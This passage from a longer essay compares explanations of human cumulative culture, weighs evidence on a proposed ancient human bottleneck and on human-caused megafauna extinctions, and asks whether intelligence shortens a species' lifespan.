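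In 2019 Derex and colleagues, including Boyd, tested whether technology can improve without people understanding how it works. They asked participants to move weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. Each participant saw the previous person's last two attempts. The wheels became much faster over chains of five people, but the later participants understood the physics no better than the first.

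This shows that people do not need a correct theory to improve a tool, but they do need to know what they are aiming for and notice when they get closer. The speed of a wheel and the range of a bow are easy to measure. It is much harder to tell whether a food taboo works, and a habit of trusting others can mislead people in such cases. Boyd and colleagues accept that this habit spreads useless and harmful practices as well as good ones.

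### Whether other animals have cumulative culture

Boyd's team also argues that intelligence varies gradually between species, while cultural learning does not. Chimpanzees can solve problems that monkeys cannot, yet they do not live in more kinds of habitat. The rhesus macaque has a far wider range than any ape except humans. In 2011 the team found no convincing case of animals gradually building up complex behaviour that no individual could learn alone.

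That claim now needs some qualification. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a machine that released peanuts if they held a drawer open while putting a ball in it. None worked it out in three months, but 14 learned after the researchers trained two others. In the same year, Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn a two-step puzzle from a trained bee, though no untrained bee had solved it alone. In 2017 Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro found that homing pigeons flew increasingly direct routes when the researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird of a pair with a beginner.

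Some animals can therefore learn things that they seem unable to invent, and others can improve on what they learn. But humans taught the skills to the first chimpanzees and bees, and the pigeons were improving a single route, which cannot get shorter than a straight line. No other species is known to combine these abilities and keep making improvements, as people did with bows and kayaks.

In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue that the main obstacle to cumulative culture in chimpanzees is social. Wild chimpanzees build on earlier techniques, but only up to sets or sequences of about three to five tools. Young chimpanzees can imitate closely when their mothers let them watch, but most other adults are less tolerant, and neighbouring groups are often hostile. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 other adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a male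 hunter-gatherer may see more than 300 men do so.

Hunter-gatherer families, by contrast, move camp every 16 days on average and often live with people who are not their relatives. Among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, one person may have up to 15 partners in a gift-exchange system called *hxaro*, some of them about 160 kilometres away. Migliano and Vinicius argue that such networks arose because foragers needed to share food and cope with shortages, and that the networks then favoured better teaching and copying. This would explain why cumulative culture took off in one kind of ape, but much of the evidence comes from foragers alive today. There is less archaeological evidence of long-distance contact, though it includes obsidian, a volcanic glass, that people carried more than 160 kilometres.

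### Brain, social system or both

Pinker treats the human brain as special, although he thinks reasoning evolved together with cooperation and language. Migliano and Vinicius put the social system first. Boyd and colleagues are harder to place, because the ability to copy accurately and choose good teachers is itself part of human psychology. They think valuable knowledge favoured bigger brains to store and use it, which would make the brain partly a product of culture.

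A good social system is not enough on its own for human success. People have raised chimpanzees in human homes with patient teachers, but the chimpanzees did not become competent members of human society. The case of the Polar Inuit suggests that an intelligent brain is not enough either. They did better with kayaks than without them, although their brains were the same either way.

We therefore cannot assign intelligence and culture fixed shares of the credit. Causal reasoning is far more useful to people who already have a good bow to improve, and they gain far more from copying when a few of them can tell why a bow keeps breaking. Boyd's side better explains how tropical foragers came to live in the Arctic, because people relying on reasoning alone would have had to start again with every generation. But the case against Pinker is weaker than they suggest, since he never claimed that one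 person could do it all, and they have not shown that a less intelligent ape with the same social life could have done it.

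## How human cognition has changed the course of life on Earth

Brains and culture, whatever their relative contributions, have together changed the prospects of other species. A species changes the course of life when it alters what evolves, survives or becomes possible afterwards, which is different from being numerous at one time. A locust swarm can contain billions of insects, but the plants they eat usually grow back within a season or two. A few cats can have a lasting effect if they eat the last flightless birds on an island.

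### Small populations for most of the human past

*Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (Hu et al., 2023) estimates from the genomes of 3,154 living people that our ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between about 930,000 and 813,000 years ago.

A small population loses genetic variation quickly, because by chance some variants fail to reach the next generation. If there are no new mutations, N breeding individuals keep a fraction 1 − 1/(2N) of their variation each generation. With 25 years to a generation, the proposed bottleneck lasted 4,680 generations and would have left

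(1 − 1/2,560)^4,680 ≈ 16%

of the original variation. So large a loss should be visible in our genomes, but other histories can leave similar traces.

Hu's team counted how many people carry each genetic variant, then used a program called FitCoal to find the population history that best explains the counts. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) conclude that the result is probably a statistical artefact. The signal appears only in African populations, although all populations should have had largely the same ancestors 900,000 years ago. In *Two blind spots in the demographic inference of human origins*, Gutenkunst (2026) writes that Deng's team found that FitCoal infers a sharp bottleneck even when given the counts expected from a smooth history. In *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, Cousins and Durvasula (2025)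 found that simpler histories fit the real counts substantially better.

FitCoal also assumes a single, freely interbreeding population, while the evidence increasingly suggests that early humans lived in separate groups that sometimes mixed. Hu's team disputes these criticisms and says that a gap in the fossil record supports the bottleneck. But in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer points to several sites that people occupied during the supposed gap. Those people may not have been our ancestors, so the sites don't rule out a bottleneck.

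An older paper, *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, used a genetic model in which the breeding population fell from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago. This is weak support for a crash, because the model assumed a sudden fall and estimated only its date. The near-extinction is therefore doubtful, but nobody in this dispute thinks our ancestors were numerous. If Hu's team is right, a lineage of large-brained toolmakers almost died out before it had much effect on the world.

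### The loss of large mammals

Humans began to change the course of life while they were still rare. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed at least a tonne, only 11 survive, according to the 2024 review *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*. The lost species include mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Small mammals and plants suffered few extinctions in the same period. The dates differ widely from place to place:

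| Region | Approximate time of the main losses (years ago) |
|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | 60,000–40,000 |
| Japan | 25,000–16,000 |
| North and South America | From 20,000–15,000, with some survivors until 7,000–5,000 |
| Antilles | 4,000 |
| Madagascar | 1,000 |
| New Zealand | 600 |

The well-dated extinctions in places where no earlier kind of human had lived happened around the time *Homo sapiens* arrived or later. New Zealand's giant flightless moas disappeared within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival.

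Several facts count against climate change, the main alternative explanation. Ice ages had come and gone for a million years, some more severe than the last, without removing large animals in this way. Elephants or their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they vanished. Most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical places, where the end of an ice age should have done them little harm.

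Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, tested the climate and human explanations on 139 large species that survived. They used each species' genome to estimate how its population had changed, then fitted a model based on temperature and rainfall to the period from 742,000 to 100,000 years ago and used it to predict later populations. The predictions were good until about 75,000 years ago and then became steadily worse, because real populations fell much further than the model predicted. Of 32 models fitted to the whole period, the best used only the arrival or spread of humans. The team estimates that the numbers, weight and energy use of large wild animals have fallen by 92–95% in 50,000 years.

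That estimate is less certain than the timing. The method compares the two copies of the genome in a single animal, and as Gutenkunst points out, researchers cannot use such data to distinguish a change in a population's size from a change in how it was divided. The estimate could therefore be wrong if the species' range broke into pieces.

Some researchers still give climate a larger role in the extinctions. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* calls the role of environmental change "multifaceted" and notes that there are few direct estimates of when species died out. Australia has no known sites where people killed the extinct animals. In South America, people hunted large animals for about 10,000 years before the last of them disappeared, which looks too slow for overhunting to have been the cause.

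We should expect extinction to be slow if hunters killed only slightly more animals than were born. Suppose a population of 100,000 shrinks by 0.2% a year. Over 40 years, a hunter would see it fall by about 8%, which is easy to miss, but after 5,000 years fewer than five animals would be left. Human hunting therefore remains the best explanation for the overall pattern, though climate may have sped up some of the losses.

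The extinctions affected many other organisms. Large scavenging birds and dung beetles died out with the animals they depended on. In tropical America, trees with large seeds lost the animals that had carried their seeds long distances. Fires became more intense in parts of Australia.

Cognition probably mattered, because adult animals of this size had few if any predators until people came with spears, traps and fire. But predators without human cognition can also cause extinctions. The thylacine, a striped marsupial hunter, disappeared from mainland Australia around the time people introduced the dingo.

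### Farming, industry and human-made mass

Since farming began, people have roughly halved the dry weight of the world's plants, from about 2,000 gigatonnes to about 1,000, mainly by clearing and managing forests. Crops make up only about 10 gigatonnes of what remains. By 2000, cropland covered 12% of ice-free land and pasture another 22%, according to *The Human Impact on All Soil-Forming Factors during the Anthropocene*.

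Farming also changed which inherited traits are useful. Wild wheat has to drop its seeds to spread, but early farmers harvested and replanted the seeds that had not fallen. Domesticated wheat now keeps its seeds on the stalk and can hardly spread without people.

Industry then added a great mass of objects. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) added up the concrete, gravel, bricks, asphalt, metal and other materials in things that people have made and still use. In 1900 these weighed about 35 gigatonnes, or 3% of the dry weight of all living things. Their mass doubled roughly every 20 years and passed that of all living things in 2020, give or take six years. By then people were adding 30 gigatonnes a year, which is more than the average body weight for every person each week. Plastic alone weighs 8 gigatonnes, twice as much as all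 animals.

The crossover date depends on what one counts. It is about 2037 if one includes the water in living things, and 2013 if one counts demolished buildings and other waste as human-made mass.

Weight is also a poor measure of effects on life, since a tonne of gravel affects life much less than a tonne of forest. Comparing human-made objects with living things is slightly unfair, because other organisms make things too. Corals and shelled sea creatures have built limestone that outweighs all human-made objects many thousands of times over, but this took hundreds of millions of years, and today they add only a few gigatonnes a year.

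The human effect on other species is easier to see in extinction rates. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* puts the current rate at 100 to 1,000 times the usual one, which is 0.1 to 1 extinction a year per million species. Among 10,000 species, a hundredfold increase from the higher usual rate means one extinction a year instead of one a century.

### Why the effects came so long after the brains

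A large brain was not enough on its own to change the course of life on Earth. By Mayr's dates, our ancestors had brains like ours about 300,000 years ago, but the wave of extinctions began perhaps 60,000 years ago, farming less than 12,000 years ago, and heavy use of fossil fuels about 200 years ago.

The human population's growth rate rose over time, so its dramatic increase was not just the late stage of steady compound growth. About 200 million people were alive 2,000 years ago, according to *Sounding the Alarm*. *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* gives one billion for about 1800, two billion for 1930 and four billion for 1974. The doubling time therefore fell from an average of nearly 800 years before 1800 to 130 years and then 44.

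Cumulative culture is the most likely reason for this acceleration. At first, large brains may have kept the human population small. Desmond and Ramsey describe the archaeologist Matt Grove's hypothesis that larger brains slowed our ancestors' reproduction and therefore their genetic evolution. On this view, learning from others then became a valuable way to adapt to a varied environment, and the capacity for culture was a response to a drawback of large brains.

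Climate probably delayed farming as well. In 2001 Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that the last ice age was too dry and changeable for people to live by growing crops, and that the air held too little carbon dioxide for plants to grow well. This would explain why people in several parts of the world began farming within a few thousand years of one another, after the climate became more stable.

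The delay may also be shorter than it looks. Large carnivores and giant tortoises declined in Africa long before our species existed. Some researchers blame earlier toolmakers such as *Homo erectus*, while others blame the climate.

### Oxygen, soils and organisms without brains

Two groups of organisms with no brains have changed the planet at least as much as humans have. Cyanobacteria, which are single cells that live in water, were the first organisms to use sunlight to split water, and they released oxygen as waste:

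carbon dioxide + water + sunlight → sugar + oxygen

At first, iron in the sea and volcanic gases absorbed the oxygen. It built up in the air only about 2.4 billion years ago, perhaps hundreds of millions of years after the first cyanobacteria, so this effect was long delayed too. The oxygen must have poisoned many microbes that had never had to cope with it. It also let other organisms burn their food, which yields roughly 15 times as much usable energy from sugar as fermentation does. Large, active animals could hardly have evolved without that energy.

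Plants spread over the land from about 470 million years ago. Their roots and the fungi that live with them broke up rock and helped make deep soils. The minerals they freed reacted with carbon dioxide and carried it to the sea, while dead trees were buried and became coal, which stored more carbon underground. The loss of carbon dioxide probably cooled the climate, though estimates of how much vary widely.

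| | Cyanobacteria | Land plants | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the main effects | Hundreds of millions of years | About 100 million years | About 50,000 years, with the fastest change in the last 200 |
| Whether the effects have reversed | No | No | Extinctions are permanent, and some added carbon dioxide will last over 100,000 years, but some animal populations have recovered |
| Species affected | Nearly all | Nearly all on land and many at sea | Most large animals and much other life on land and at sea, but few microbes deep underground |
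| Whether anyone foresaw the effects | No | No | Hardly at first, but increasingly since the nineteenth century |

Cyanobacteria have affected far more species than humans have, and their effects have lasted far longer, so organisms without intelligence can also redirect evolution. Humans stand out for speed, having done in tens of thousands of years what took other organisms tens or hundreds of millions. This matters because many species can adapt to a slow change but not to a fast one.

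Foresight is the other real difference between humans and cyanobacteria, which could never have decided to release less oxygen. The hunters who killed the last mammoths also lacked foresight, since they could not have known that these were the last. But in 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the Earth. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

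People have also reversed some declines on purpose. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* reports that since the 1960s, European bison have increased more than 160-fold and wolves in Europe about 19-fold. But people don't always act on what they foresee. They have known for more than a century that carbon dioxide warms the planet, and they have produced most of their emissions since learning this.

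### Energy expansions and major transitions

In 2017 the biologist Olivia Judson divided the history of life into five "energy expansions", each of which began when organisms gained a new source of energy. *Bioenergetics evolution* lists these sources as geochemical energy, sunlight, oxygen, flesh and fire. The earliest cells lived on chemical reactions between rocks and water. Some of their descendants evolved the ability to capture sunlight, then to use the oxygen this produced. Animals later got their energy by eating one another. Fire needs oxygen and plant fuel, so it depended on the earlier expansions.

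Only humans make and control fire, so Judson's scheme ranks our species with cyanobacteria. The amount of energy humans use supports this ranking. Counting the heat that power stations waste, it is now a little over a quarter of what land plants store. But most of that energy comes from coal, oil and gas, which hold energy that plants and plankton captured from sunlight long ago. Until people get most of their energy from other sources, they are using up an old supply more than adding a new one.

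John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed a different list in 1995. Their major transitions are changes in how organisms store and pass on information, and in many of them separate units also joined into a larger whole. The list includes the origin of chromosomes, cells with a nucleus, sex, many-celled bodies and insect colonies, and ends with human society with language as the eighth transition.

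Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, raises the objection that language involves only one species, while the other seven transitions each affected thousands to billions. He defends language's place on the list by arguing that human intelligence is a break from anything in other primates. A simpler answer is that it is too early to judge language by the number of species it affects. Cells with a nucleus also seem to have arisen in a single lineage, and their descendants took hundreds of millions of years to become numerous and varied, so anyone counting species early on would have dismissed them. This doesn't show that language will have similar effects.

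Language fits the part of the definition about information well, because people can pass on an unlimited range of ideas without changing any genes. It is a poor fit for the part about joining units. A liver cell cannot reproduce on its own, and most worker ants leave reproduction to a queen, but people still have their own children, so an ant colony meets this part of the definition better than a human city does. Many-celled bodies also evolved at least 25 times, according to *Whither life?*, while human-like language has appeared once.

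Miles also claims that culture has ended natural selection on human behaviour, so people cannot become any more intelligent. Even if culture has weakened selection on intelligence, it has not ended selection in general. Most adult mammals cannot digest the sugar in milk, but after people learned to keep cattle and other dairy animals, digesting it became useful, and mutations that let adults do so spread in Europe, Africa and the Middle East.

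During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, soldiers killed about 90% of the elephants in Gorongosa National Park, many of them for ivory. In 2021 Shane Campbell-Staton and colleagues reported that the share of females born without tusks had risen from about 18% before the war to 51% after it. Tusks had helped elephants for millions of years, but within 15 years human demand for ivory had made elephants with tusks more likely to be killed.

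In these cases, learned practices outlasted the people who began them and changed which inherited traits were useful. This meets part of the test for whether intelligence changes what a lineage can become. The cases put human cognition in the same class as the energy expansions, but its place among the major transitions is less certain.

### Whether intelligence shortens a species' life

In his debate with Sagan, Mayr wrote that civilisations "inevitably are short-lived". He counted at least 20 in the past 10,000 years, only one of which learned to send radio signals. But a people can survive the end of its civilisation. The classic Maya cities fell more than 1,000 years ago, yet millions of people still speak Mayan languages. Mayr's examples are therefore weak evidence of how long our species will last.

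Intelligence could shorten a species' life because a clever species quickly gains power, some of which can destroy it, and even a small yearly risk adds up. If nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and similar threats together carried a hypothetical 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the species would have only about an even chance of lasting 700 years.

*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* gives a more specific version. It starts from research on cities, where output and energy use grow faster than population. Such growth leads to crises. A society can escape each one through a major innovation, but the innovations have to come faster and faster. Eventually the society either collapses or deliberately gives up growth for stability. This idea rests on a long extrapolation, since no global civilisation has yet done either.

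Sagan thought technology could help a civilisation survive longer. Asteroids and comets sometimes hit the Earth, as one did when the dinosaurs died out, and he put the chance of an impact that would destroy civilisation at about 1 in 2,000 per century. Only a species with advanced technology can see such an object coming and deflect it. He concluded that natural selection would force any long-lived civilisation to develop radio and radar.

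Mayr objected that the survivors of earlier impacts would not be selected for knowing about electronics. He was right about natural selection in the ordinary sense, which requires competing variants that pass on their differences. Sagan's claim works better as a description of which civilisations last. If impacts eventually destroy every civilisation that can't prevent them, the very old civilisations will be the ones that can. This does not explain how they acquired the technology.

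Later events have partly confirmed Sagan's view. Astronomers have now found most of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of the known ones is on course to hit Earth in the next century. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos, which cut the time it takes to orbit a larger asteroid by about half an hour.

Even so, asteroid defence offsets only a little of the danger from technology. Impacts as large as the one that ended the age of dinosaurs happen perhaps once in 100 million years, which is a chance of about 1 in a million per century. If our technology carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction per century, it would be about 1,000 times as dangerous as the asteroids it could deflect. Technology also protects people from famine, disease and perhaps the effects of giant volcanic eruptions, but the total natural risk seems to be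 small.

Our species has lasted about 300,000 years, which suggests that its risk of extinction over that time was no more than about 1 in 100,000 per year. If the risk had been higher, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than 5%. Observer selection weakens this reasoning, since only survivors can do the calculation, but the long histories of other large mammals suggest that the figure is about right.

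We can learn very little from the same method about the dangers we have created ourselves. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years, which is long enough to make an extinction risk of more than about 4% a year unlikely. It is too short to distinguish a risk of 1% a year, which would probably drive us extinct within a few centuries, from a risk of one in a million a year.

The long-term effect on other life is just as uncertain. After the worst mass extinctions, life took millions of years to recover its former variety, and the animals that became common were often quite different from those common before. The oldest widespread human effects began about 60,000 years ago, so almost everything that will evolve because of them has yet to appear.
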